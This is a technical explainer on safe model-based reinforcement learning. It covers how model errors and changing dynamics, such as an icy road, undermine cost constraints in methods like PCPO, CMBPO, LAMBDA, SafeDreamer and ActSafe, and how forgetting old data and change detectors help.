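The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways to learn from simulated trajectories. A program can add them to the real data, train the policy and its value functions entirely on them, or differentiate through the model. Differentiating means calculating how a small change in the policy would change the reward and cost predicted several steps later.

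### How model errors move the constraint

A PCPO update needs the reward gradient $g$, the cost gradient $a$ and the current cost minus the limit, $b$. If the trajectories are simulated, errors in the model can affect all three.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the true values were $g=(1,0)$, $a=(1,1)$ and $b=-0.5$. The table shows what happens when one of these values is wrong in the model.

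| Model's mistake | Update ends at | True change in reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.75, −0.25) | +0.75 | at the limit |
| $g$ estimated as (0, 1) | (−0.25, 0.75) | −0.25 | at the limit |
| $a$ estimated as (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.5 over |
| $b$ estimated as −1 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.5 over |

If the reward gradient is wrong, the update loses reward but still ends within the true limit. A wrong cost gradient tilts the boundary of the acceptable set, and a wrong estimate of the current cost shifts it. In both cases PCPO enforces the wrong constraint, and its own calculations show no violation.

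The two unsafe updates also earn the most reward, so a policy that keeps improving inside the model tends to drift toward such mistakes. A planner can exploit a model error too, but it replans from the real state at the next step. A policy may go through hundreds of updates on the same faulty model before the vehicle drives again.

The current cost is the easiest of the three to correct, because the vehicle can measure it on the real floor. The model then only has to predict how the cost will change. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, derive a bound for this case:

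$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi)+\frac{L_C}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\Delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad \epsilon=\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2+2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big).$$

The second term is the change in cost that the model predicts, and the third is a margin for error. $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest change in the policy in any state, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's largest error. Both are measured in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. $\Delta$ limits how much the estimate of total cost can change in a single step.

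With $\gamma=0.99$, $\Delta=1$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.01$, the margin is about 4 for a perfect model and about 12 for a model with $\epsilon_m=0.01$. The model error appears only in products with $\epsilon_\pi$, so it adds nothing to the margin if the policy stays the same. Small policy updates therefore limit the effect of model error as well as the error from PCPO's linear approximation.

### How prediction errors accumulate

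The error is much larger if the model has to predict the total cost by itself. Suppose its prediction for each step is within 0.01 of the truth in total variation. A simulated trajectory and a real one can then be matched so that they reach the same next state with a probability of at least 99%. After $t$ steps, the probability that they have separated is at most $0.01t$. If the cost of a step is between 0 and 1, the expected cost at step $t$ is therefore wrong by at most $0.01t$. Over ten undiscounted steps, the total error is at most

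$$0.01\,(1+2+\dots+10)=0.55 .$$

The bound grows roughly with the square of the length, so for 100 steps it is 50.5. With a discount of 0.99 and no end to the episode, it is

$$0.01\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}t\,\gamma^{t}=\frac{0.01\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}=99 .$$

The highest possible discounted cost is 100, so this bound is almost no help in judging whether the policy is safe. A lemma by Zanger and colleagues about the states a policy visits leads to the same bound. Replacing $0.01t$ with the exact probability of separation, $1-0.99^t$, lowers the bound only to about 50, half the maximum.

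These are worst cases because they assume that after the trajectories separate, one incurs the full cost at every step and the other incurs none. But an error of 0.01 per step is optimistic. If the vehicle's next position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm, an error that small requires the predicted mean to be within about 0.25 mm of the true mean.

This is why most methods use short simulated trajectories, or *rollouts*. To train on a 200-step episode, a program can take recorded states from throughout the episode and simulate ten steps from each. Because each rollout starts from a real state, errors accumulate over only ten steps.

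A ten-step rollout doesn't include later costs, so they have to be estimated by a *cost critic*, a network that predicts the total cost still to come. This brings back some of the error. After ten steps, the simulated vehicle has up to a 10% chance of being in the wrong state. If the critic's estimates differ by up to 20 between states, that adds as much as 2 to the original error of 0.55, even if the critic is perfect. Zanger and colleagues also note that shorter rollouts depend more on the critics, which can make training unstable.

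### Adjusting how much to rely on the model

Zanger and colleagues' algorithm, CMBPO (constrained model-based policy optimization), adjusts its rollout length according to how much its ensemble's predictions differ. It uses CPO's update instead of PCPO's and trains seven networks that each predict a mean and a variance. As in TS1, it picks a random network at each simulated step, but it uses only the predicted mean, so the simulated rollouts never include random slipping. The designer supplies the cost function, so the model doesn't have to learn what counts as unsafe.

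CMBPO measures disagreement as the average KL divergence between pairs of networks. It ends a rollout when the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. Rollouts started at five to seven steps, depending on the task, and could grow longer as the model improved.

CMBPO also mixes real data into each update. If $D$ is the average disagreement and $\alpha$ is the share of real data, it keeps $(1-\alpha)D$ below a second limit. With a limit of 0.6, a disagreement of 1 requires 40% real data and a disagreement of 2 requires 70%. The added real data reduces the influence of bad predictions but doesn't correct them.

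Zanger and colleagues tested CMBPO on three simulated tasks. An ant robot had to run without getting close to walls, a half-cheetah had to keep its distance from a moving object, and an ant had to run around a circle inside a safe corridor. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each method accumulated during training before it produced a policy that met the constraint and reached a set reward.

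| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Half-cheetah, moving object | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Ant, circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

CMBPO took 1.7 to 29 times fewer unsafe steps than CPO during training because it needed far less real experience. It used 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than the model-free methods, but kept to the limit slightly less consistently. Even its best result includes about 18,000 unsafe steps, and the comparison is based on only four runs of CMBPO and two of each other method.

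Adaptive rollouts clearly did better than a fixed schedule of increasing lengths, but the benefit of adaptive mixing was less clear. Zanger and colleagues attribute CMBPO's poor performance in early tests on Safety Gym to information missing from the robot's observations and to strong correlations between parts of the state.

### Learning from camera images

A robot that observes only camera images needs a model that retains information about what has left its field of view. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, which uses a recurrent latent model to summarise all the images seen so far and predict the reward and the cost. LAMBDA differentiates through these predictions to improve the policy and uses a Lagrangian method to enforce the constraint.

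LAMBDA trains one model and estimates a distribution over its weights from the values they take during training, rather than training several large models. It samples several versions of the model from this distribution, simulates the policy in each, and uses the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost to train the policy. Using the highest cost makes the policy account for the worst case among the samples, and using the highest reward encourages it to try promising behaviour where the model's predictions are uncertain.

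As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, using 64-by-64-pixel images and a cost limit of 25. LAMBDA was the only method whose final policies met the limit on all six tasks, though it failed to learn one of them, which required pushing a box to a goal. It trained for one or two million steps per task, while the published model-free results used for comparison took 10 million, or 100 million for a four-legged robot. A version that averaged over the sampled models found policies that were less safe and earned less reward. That comparison changed both the reward and cost estimates, so it supports the combination of optimism and caution but doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

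In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) aimed for a final policy with almost no violations. They added a cost model and a cost critic to DreamerV3 and lowered the cost limit from 25 to 2. A limit of zero could rule out every policy, because the model may predict a small cost even in safe places. For example, a false prediction of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over a 1,000-step episode.

On five image-based tasks, the version of SafeDreamer that trains a policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues gave LAMBDA the same limit of 2. In two further tasks, they compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, which has no constraint:

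| Task | SafeDreamer: reward / cost | DreamerV3: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Racing without skidding | 763 / 0.04 | 775 / 580 |
| Driving a track without hitting barriers | 25.3 / 0.43 | 32.2 / 56.4 |

Avoiding skids cost less than 2% of the reward, while avoiding barriers cost about a fifth.

SafeDreamer's safety depends on what its latent code contains. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the code to reproduce the camera image, the cost did not fall. If the code leaves out a small obstacle, the cost model can't predict a collision with it, and the policy can't learn to avoid it.

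### Violations during training

LAMBDA's policies were safe by the end of training, but its average cost per step during training was similar to that of the model-free methods. Yarden As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy the constraints while the policy is still learning.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) addresses this problem. Its algorithm considers only policies whose expected cost is within the limit under every plausible model. At first, it chooses the one expected to visit the most uncertain states, to collect useful data. Suppose the limit is 1 and three policies have worst-case costs of 0.2, 0.8 and 3, with the third being the most informative. ActSafe runs the more informative of the first two. As the model improves, the third policy's worst-case cost may fall below 1. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward.

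As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs during this exploration meets the expected-cost limit. Unlike the SafeMPC theorem, their result allows random dynamics. It assumes a Gaussian process model whose kernel suits the true dynamics, Gaussian noise, limits on how quickly the dynamics and the cost change, and at least one policy already known to be safe. Like PCPO, ActSafe constrains only expected cost.

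The theorem also gives how many episodes are enough to find a nearly optimal policy among those ActSafe can safely reach. This number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

In tests with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cartpole, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. Without caution about model errors, the same method incurred costs but ended with more reward. These experiments used a sampling-based planner with a large penalty instead of the theorem's search, so they support the cautious rule but don't test the proof.

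For camera images, ActSafe trains a policy inside an ensemble of latent models. It adds the ensemble's disagreement, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted cost. A *logarithmic barrier* pushes the policy away from the cost limit before the policy reaches it. With a limit of 25, the push is proportional to $1/(25-J_C)$, where $J_C$ is the cost, so it is 20 times as strong at a cost of 24 as at 5. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with a Lagrangian method, the policy broke the constraint during training.

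The image-based version of ActSafe starts by collecting data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement. That is only 4% of its 5 million training steps, but a real robot would need supervision or a padded floor for all 200 episodes. After this period, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's trained policy and CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

In these tests, SafeDreamer generally did worse than LAMBDA on both safety and reward, whereas in its own paper it was the safer of the two. The tests by As and colleagues used a limit of 25 instead of 2 and gave the methods the same ratio of training updates to real steps. Either change could have affected the result, so it's unclear from the two papers which method is safer.

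The 2026 method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* met the limit in every reported training episode. Its neural-network version relied on earlier data, as did ActSafe's image-based version.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy from recordings alone, using DreamerV3 to predict what would happen next and how safe it would be. The policy can't cause an accident during training because it never drives, but this also means that errors in the model won't show up until the policy drives a car.

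*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. It simulates the robot's actions in a model that predicts video and trains the policy there with a Lagrangian constraint. The video model processes the actions in short blocks and starts each new block from its own imperfect predictions, so errors still accumulate over long tasks.

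### Planning compared with a trained policy

To compare planning directly with policy training, As and colleagues replaced LAMBDA's policy with the robust cross-entropy planner of Liu and colleagues. Both used the same latent model, and the trained policy did considerably better. But the planner had no critic and ignored anything beyond its short horizon, so the test doesn't show that planning itself caused the worse result.

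SafeDreamer provides a fairer comparison because its planners also use critics. Its results depended on the task. When obstacles moved, a planner earned more reward than the trained policy, perhaps because it could predict their movements at each step. When the robot had to push a box, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, while the planners struggled to find this trick. Huang and colleagues suggest that a limited number of short plans is unlikely to include such a precise movement.

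To choose each action, SafeDreamer's planner simulates 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds, which takes 45,000 predictions. The trained policy only encodes the latest image and runs one more network. Huang and colleagues developed the version with a trained policy for tasks that require fast decisions, but they don't report how long either version takes to choose an action.

Training a policy moves most of this computation to an earlier stage. LAMBDA used 12 million simulated steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps, or 12,000 per real step. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four steps, so its planner makes about 11,000 predictions per real step. The models differ, but these figures suggest that while the robot is learning, training a policy may not take less computation than planning. The policy saves computation after learning ends, because a planner would still have to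 search. LAMBDA's updates also run between episodes, so the robot doesn't have to wait for them while it moves.

**New constraints.** Suppose the vehicle has learned to stay 40 cm from the hazard and its owner now wants 60 cm. A PETS-style planner that predicts positions can apply the new distance to its next plan. A trained policy needs more training because the old distance is built into its weights. If the model is accurate along the wider route, that training can happen in simulation and may not require any new driving.

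The advantage is smaller for a planner with a latent model. SafeDreamer's planner compares predicted cost with a limit at every decision, so a user could change the limit without retraining, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this. A new type of hazard would require new cost labels, and possibly a new latent code if the old one doesn't represent that hazard.

**Violations during training.** A planner can reject a dangerous action just before the vehicle takes it, while a policy relies on what it learned in earlier updates. Planning should therefore lead to fewer violations, but the published experiments don't isolate this effect. ActSafe's planner had no violations, but it used Gaussian processes on two small tasks, while its trained policy learned from images.

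A designer can also combine a trained policy with a planner, as Latyshev and colleagues do in SPOWL. The policy gives the planner a fallback when its search fails, but the robot still has to wait for the search. SPOWL uses the same learned model to evaluate the planned action and the policy's, so an error in that model can make the planned action look safer than the policy's when it is not.

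## Why do these methods fail when the dynamics change?

PETS assumes that the dynamics of the system it models do not change. Chua and colleagues state this assumption when they describe TS∞, and the rest of the algorithm relies on it too, because PETS keeps training on every transition it has recorded. This is a sensible use of scarce data while the dynamics stay fixed, but if they change, as when a road freezes, most of the data describe the old dynamics, and PETS has no mechanism for identifying which transitions are out of date.

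### What can change

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a changing environment with a variable $z_t$ that is hidden from the agent. The next state depends on the state, the action and $z_t$. For a car, $z_t$ might be the grip of the road. Changes in the dynamics differ in how $z_t$ varies over time, and the cost function can change even when $z_t$ doesn't.

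| Kind of change | Example | Are the old data still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change | The road freezes overnight | No |
| Gradual drift | The brake pads wear down | A little less each week |
| Hidden change between episodes | The car carries a different load on each trip | For some trips only |
| Changed cost function | A traffic lane becomes a cycle path | Yes for motion, no for cost |
| Shift caused by the agent's own learning | A better policy drives faster than the old one | Yes, but they cover lower speeds |

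The last row is the ordinary problem that ensembles are meant to handle. As the policy improves, the car reaches unfamiliar states, where the networks' predictions may differ. Driving there adds data that remain correct. In the other rows, the car can take a familiar action in a familiar state and get a different outcome than before.

Hidden changes in dynamics between episodes cause problems because no single set of dynamics is correct for every episode. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) note in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* that PETS trains its ensemble to represent uncertainty within one environment. They study cases where the agent is uncertain about which environment it is in, such as a cartpole whose pole length varies between environments.

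The cost function can change while the dynamics model stays accurate. Most safe learning methods fix their constraints at design time, according to *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and a later shift can invalidate what the agent has learned about which states and actions are safe. If the designer wrote the cost as a formula, someone can edit it. But RCE learns its cost from examples, so thousands of old labels would still mark a new cycle path as safe to drive on. The model would still predict the car's motion correctly, and the only evidence of the change would be the costs the car incurs by driving there.

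### Old data outweigh new

Take a car that brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road, with random variation between steps that has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The model has learned from 10,000 braking samples. Then the road ices over, and braking falls to 4 m/s². After 100 samples on ice, the average of all the data is

$$\frac{10{,}000\times 8+100\times 4}{10{,}100}\approx 7.96 .$$

From 10 m/s, a car that brakes at $a$ m/s² stops in $10^2/(2a)$ metres. Using its estimate of $a$, the planner predicts a stopping distance of 6.3 m, but the car needs 12.5 m. The standard error of the estimate is only about 0.01, so the estimate appears very precise by the usual statistics.

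A neural network trained on these data makes the same mistake, because the PETS loss is lowest when the predicted mean equals the average outcome for a given input. Replanning doesn't help either, because by the time measurements show that the car is moving faster than predicted, it is already braking as hard as it can. PETS also doesn't use the 100 icy samples until it retrains after the trial.

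More data corrects the pooled estimate slowly. The estimate reaches 6 m/s² after 10,000 icy samples and comes within 10% of the true value only after 90,000. Collecting 90,000 samples at ten per second takes two and a half hours of continuous braking.

A model fitted to only the last 200 samples recovers much sooner:

| Icy samples so far | Estimate from all data | Expected stop | Estimate from last 200 | Expected stop |
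|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 m/s² | 6.3 m | 8.00 m/s² | 6.3 m |
| 100 | 7.96 m/s² | 6.3 m | 6.00 m/s² | 8.3 m |
| 200 | 7.92 m/s² | 6.3 m | 4.00 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| 10,000 | 6.00 m/s² | 8.3 m | 4.00 m/s² | 12.5 m |

Even the window's estimate is badly wrong at 100 samples, when the window contains equal amounts of data from before and after the change. The window also makes the estimate noisier when nothing changes, with a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.01. This extra noise hardly matters for a single number, but it matters a great deal for a network that predicts 17 components of a robot's state, because the window holds only 200 transitions, as many as the vehicle in the earlier examples had after its first random trial.

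Old data cause this problem only where they overlap with the new data. If the car had never braked from above 20 m/s on a dry road, there would be no dry-road samples at those speeds to conflict with the icy ones, and the model would learn the icy ones quickly. A well-explored system therefore adapts most slowly where its model was most reliable before the change.

PCPO avoids this failure because it discards its data after every round, but its theorem compares two policies in the same environment. Under the theorem, the cost cannot increase if an update leaves the policy unchanged, but the ice can raise the cost of that same policy.

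### Networks that agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal the mistake. Each of the five networks trains on its own random draw of 10,100 samples, which contains 100 icy ones, give or take 10. If each network learned the average of its draw, the five estimates would lie within a few hundredths of 7.96 m/s². Their shared error, an extreme case of the correlated error described earlier, would be more than 300 times as large as their typical disagreement.

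If the state contains only position and speed, an ensemble trained on dry roads receives the same input on ice as on a dry road. Until the networks are retrained, their disagreement doesn't change, so a planner that sets its safety margin from that disagreement keeps the same margin on ice.

### Two regimes mistaken for noise

Suppose the road is icy on half of all days, and the model has 10,000 samples from each condition. Braking averages 8 m/s² on dry days and 4 m/s² on icy days, with a variance of 1 within each condition. Each average is 2 m/s² from the overall mean of 6 m/s², so the overall variance is 1 + 2² = 5. The network therefore learns a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of about 2.2 m/s², and treats the difference between dry and icy days as aleatoric uncertainty.

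The one-step prediction is wide enough to include both dry and icy roads, but the predicted distances for a whole stop are wrong because trajectory sampling draws new noise at every step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a simulated car brakes weakly at some steps and strongly at others, and the differences mostly cancel. The simulated stopping distances cluster around 8.3 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 m. The real car stops in about 6.3 m on dry days and 12.5 m on icy ones, and almost no simulated car travels that far.

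A planner with a chance constraint would accept a plan that leaves 11 m to stop, since well under 1% of particles need more. On an icy day the car would reach the hazard at about 3.5 m/s. TS∞ was meant for uncertainty that persists through a plan, but it doesn't help here because every network has learned the same blend of the two conditions. More driving only makes the estimates settle more firmly on 6 and 2.2.

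The underlying problem is that the state doesn't include whether the road is icy. If the planner could infer this from the car's recent braking, it would have a narrow prediction for icy roads and another for dry roads, instead of one broad prediction covering both.

### Guarantees computed for the old system

The braking example shows why SafeMPC's theorem requires fixed dynamics. On the dry road, the car's terminal set is $x\ge v^2/16$, where $x$ is the distance to the hazard. A car travelling at 10 m/s and 6.25 m away is just inside this set. On ice, the same car enters the hazard at 7.1 m/s even under full braking.

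Recursive feasibility also fails. On ice, the true distance shrinks twice as fast as the stopping distance the controller calculates. A car on the edge of the safe set immediately leaves it, and the stored backup plan is useless because SafeMPC certified it with the old dynamics. A barrier function based on $x-v^2/16$ fails in the same way, because when its value is zero, no available action keeps it from becoming negative.

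The confidence region around the model gives no protection. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, point out that the variance of a Gaussian process reflects only statistical uncertainty about a function that doesn't change. It can be tiny while the prediction error is large. They adapt an earlier result to give a bound that does allow for change. For a model trained on the last $p$ episodes before episode $n$, with high probability,

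$$|f_n-\mu|\ \le\ \beta\,\sigma+\xi_p\sum_{s=n-p}^{n-1}\|f_{s+1}-f_s\|,\qquad \xi_p=\frac{2k_{\max}}{\lambda^2}\sqrt{p\,(1+\lambda^2)\,\gamma_p}.$$

The first term is the usual confidence region. The second adds up how much the dynamics have changed over the episodes whose data the model uses. Here $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $k_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the kernel, and $\gamma_p$ is the most information that $p$ episodes could provide.

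With illustrative values of $k_{\max}=\lambda=1$, $p=50$ and $\gamma_p=20$, the multiplier $\xi_p$ is about 89, so a total change of 0.01 widens the region by 0.89. Keeping four times as many episodes at least doubles the multiplier and adds more changes to the sum. A designer could use this wider region in a planner like SafeMPC, but would need a limit on future drift, which past data cannot provide, and the region might soon be too wide for any plan to pass the safety check.

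### What happened to trained models after a change

Iten and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the effect of keeping old data. On a simulated pendulum modelled by a Gaussian process, they compared learners that keep only recent episodes with one that keeps every episode. The motor's maximum torque was halved from episode 10 onward. The learners that kept only recent episodes recovered, but the one that kept every episode never did, and its total shortfall in reward grew linearly.

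They repeated the comparison with neural-network ensembles on the pendulum, half-cheetah and hopper (a one-legged robot), with actuators that weakened at three rates. All the learners did about equally well while the dynamics were fixed, but the one that kept all its data fell behind once the actuators began to weaken. The causes are harder to separate in these tests than in the Gaussian process test, because the learners that forgot old data also partly reset their networks' weights at intervals.

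Iten and colleagues also ran the experiment on a real radio-controlled car that had to rotate and park. At first, the car drifted into place. From episode 14, they gradually lowered the maximum throttle until the car could no longer drift into place and had to park conventionally. After 30 episodes, the learner that kept all its data couldn't complete the manoeuvre, but one that periodically deleted its stored data could. Lowering the throttle is a fairly gentle test of safety because it makes the car slower, and weakening the brakes would have been a harsher one.

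All of those learners kept training after the change, but other experiments stop training the agent before altering the robot. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* used MBPO to train a policy inside an ensemble, then changed the torso mass and friction of a hopper, and the joint damping and gear ratio of a robot arm. Reward fell as the parameters moved away from their training values. Planning with the same unaltered model helped the arm but often did not make the hopper more robust. Planning against deliberately pessimistic versions of the model's predictions helped in every case.

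The UDUC experiments covered a much wider range of changes. Zhang and colleagues trained a walker with a joint damping of 0.1 and a contact friction of 0.7. The test values went up to 10 for damping and ranged from 0.01 to 2.0 for friction. Every agent, including those trained with the UDUC loss, did worse as the parameters moved further from their training values.

These experiments show that performance suffers when the dynamics change, but they measured reward, so they provide little evidence of how often a constrained planner would break its limit. Lost reward partly reflects accidents for a hopper, because a fall ends its episode, but a car with weak brakes can earn full reward on every trip until one ends in a collision. The experiments also do not track how ensemble disagreement differs before and after the change, which a designer would need to know before using disagreement as an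 alarm.

### When an ensemble does give warning

Disagreement can rise after a change if the change pushes the agent into unfamiliar states. Once the car slides sideways on the ice, its combination of heading and speed is rare in the training data, so the networks' predictions may disagree, but this warning comes after the car has lost control. A robot with a slightly heavier torso might drift into unfamiliar postures well before it falls, which would leave time to react.

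This may explain why ensembles have done well in some tests. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three uncertainty methods on simple simulated tasks with altered physical parameters and on visual tasks with corrupted images. Ensembles were the best at detecting the altered conditions and the most consistent across environments. This doesn't show that they are reliable enough to trigger an emergency stop, but it is evidence that they can detect some changes.

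Training can also make an ensemble more likely to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) does this with an ensemble that estimates the total future reward of each action. It argues that high disagreement then strongly indicates a changed environment, and that agreement indicates familiar dynamics. The second claim is less reliable than the first because these networks, too, receive only a state and an action, so they can agree about a familiar state even when the road has become icy.

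Comparing predictions with what actually happens is a more direct way to detect a change in dynamics than measuring disagreement within the ensemble. A model of braking on a dry road predicts that the car will slow by 0.8 m/s in 0.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. On ice, the car slows by only about 0.4 m/s. The first braking step is therefore about four standard deviations from the prediction, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 steps. Checking the predictions can thus reveal the ice almost immediately, even when all the ensemble members agree.

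Several methods detect a change in dynamics by comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) calls this principle "anomaly detection by prediction failure". *TRIAGE* (2026) compares the ensemble's average prediction with the observed transition and calls the result an epistemic signal, although it measures prediction error rather than disagreement between the networks. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, has a separate detector for each. One scores the variance of the networks' predictions. The other, PEDM, draws many predictions from a PETS-like ensemble and scores the distance from the observed state to the closest prediction.

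*OOD-RL-Bench* tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated lunar landing. Several detectors identified sudden regime switches accurately, but delayed observations and changes in how the system responds to actions remained difficult to detect. An icy road seems more like these difficult cases, because a car cruising in a straight line may show no sign of the ice until it brakes.

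The way researchers evaluate detectors can make them look much better than they are. Prediction errors often grow towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a detector whose score simply rises with time will appear to detect a fault introduced partway through. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score with the score at the same moment in a matching undisturbed episode. Under this comparison, one detector's AUROC (the probability that a disturbed step scores higher than a normal one) fell from 0.90 to 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

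The same researchers extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their own detector compares a model that predicts the next state with one that reconstructs the previous state, and it had the highest AUROC, 0.958. A control version with only the next-state model did about as well on AUROC and raised the alarm sooner, and the researchers recommend it. Much of the benefit came from averaging the score over 20 steps.

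Even at 0.958, a threshold that caught 95% of disturbed steps also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. In a 200-step episode with no disturbance, that would be about 26 false alarms, though averaging probably bunches them together. Averaging over 20 steps also takes two seconds at ten steps per second, and a car travelling at 10 m/s on ice needs 2.5 seconds to stop.

### What theory says about learning under change

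If the world can change without limit, a learner can't keep up, so theorists usually assume a *variation budget*, a cap on the total change. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures the change in the dynamics across $M$ episodes of $H$ steps as

$$B_P=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sup_{s,a}\ \big\|P^{m}_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-P^{m+1}_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1 ,$$

and adds a similar sum for the reward. For each pair of successive episodes, this takes the state and action whose outcome probabilities change the most. As *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes, a budget covers both slow and abrupt change. If the budget simply counted lost braking power, a sudden drop of 4 m/s² and forty drops of 0.1 m/s² would use the same amount. For the car's safety they are very different.

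Performance under change is usually measured by *dynamic regret*, the total reward lost relative to an ideal agent that uses the best policy for each episode's dynamics. A lower bound in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) shows that some of this loss is unavoidable. It concerns linear bandits, simple problems in which the learner picks an action each round and its expected reward is a linear function of $d$ features. For any learner, over $T$ rounds with a budget of $B$, the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as

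$$d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

In the proof, an opponent splits the $T$ rounds into blocks of $H$ rounds and starts a new problem in each. The learner loses at least about $d\sqrt H$ per block, or $dT/\sqrt H$ in total. Shorter blocks increase the total loss, but every restart uses up some of the budget, which limits how short the blocks can be. The average loss per round still shrinks towards zero if the budget stays fixed, but not if it grows in proportion to $T$. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) observes that the lower bound also applies to bandits with constraints, because an unconstrained problem is a special case of a constrained one.

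Iten and colleagues prove an upper bound for model-based learning in continuous systems. With $N$ episodes, a total change of $P_N$ and a model trained on at most $p$ recent episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

$$N\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_p^3}{p}}+\gamma_p\,p^{3/2}P_N .$$

The first term is the error from having little data, and the second is the error from using stale data. With 10,000 episodes and a total change of 1, ignoring $\gamma_p$ and the constants, the bound is about 3,200 if the learner keeps 10 episodes and 2,000 if it keeps 100. If it keeps all 10,000, the bound is about a million, or 100 per episode, which is too large to be useful. This doesn't prove that a learner that keeps all its data must do that badly, though the experiments by Iten and colleagues also suggest that keeping everything hurts performance. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are fixed within each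 episode, so it doesn't directly cover a car that hits ice halfway through a trip, but they say it can be extended.

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) bounds both regret and constraint violation for CMDPs with a linear structure, without requiring the variation budget in advance. Over $K$ episodes, both bounds grow as $K^{7/8}$. The bound on average violation per episode therefore falls as $K^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many episodes. A refined method improves the rate to $K^{3/4}$, which reduces that factor to 16. By tightening the constraint slightly, the algorithm can also bring its bound on total violation to zero, given enough episodes.

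Learning safely is even harder when an adversary picks the rewards and constraints. No algorithm can then make both its average regret and its average violation shrink to zero when compared with the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraints on average. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty grows smoothly with the amount of change. Its algorithms keep both total regret and total violation to roughly $\sqrt T+C$, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $C$ measures how far the environment departs from a fixed one. Over 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 if nothing changes and 1,100 if $C$ is 1,000. The total includes only positive violations, so a safe episode can't cancel an unsafe one.

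All these bounds cover totals over many episodes, and a total can be small even if the one violation it contains is a serious crash. When the change is abrupt, no learning algorithm can remove that risk by itself. Until the car first brakes on ice, its data are the same as on a dry road, so any learner behaves the same way on both. If the car approaches a hazard at 10 m/s and starts braking 6.3 m away, it stops safely on the dry road but crashes on the icy one. To be safe on both, it must start braking 12.5 m away, or slow to about 7 m/s before it comes within 6.3 m, even when the road is dry.

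## What has been tried to keep planners safe when the dynamics change?

When a car reaches ice, its planner needs data from the ice to correct its model, but collecting that data may cause a crash. Some methods reduce how much new data the planner needs, and others make the car drive more cautiously until the model has adapted to the ice.

### Forgetting old data after a change

The simplest approach is to train only on recent data, as Iten and colleagues did, but this discards useful data even when nothing has changed. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the weight of old data only when a change seems likely.

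ARCADE trains a network in advance to turn each state and action into a list of features $z$. During operation this network stays fixed, and ARCADE updates only the weights that turn the features into a prediction. Each update is a short calculation, so there is no need to retrain the network. A matrix $\Lambda$ records how much evidence supports the current weights:

$$\Lambda_k=\gamma_k\,\Lambda_{k-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,z_kz_k^{\top},$$

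where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Normally $\gamma_k=1$ and evidence accumulates. After a change, $\gamma_k=\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.01$, 10,000 braking samples from a dry road would carry the weight of one sample, and ten samples on ice would bring the estimated braking from 8 to about 4.4 m/s².

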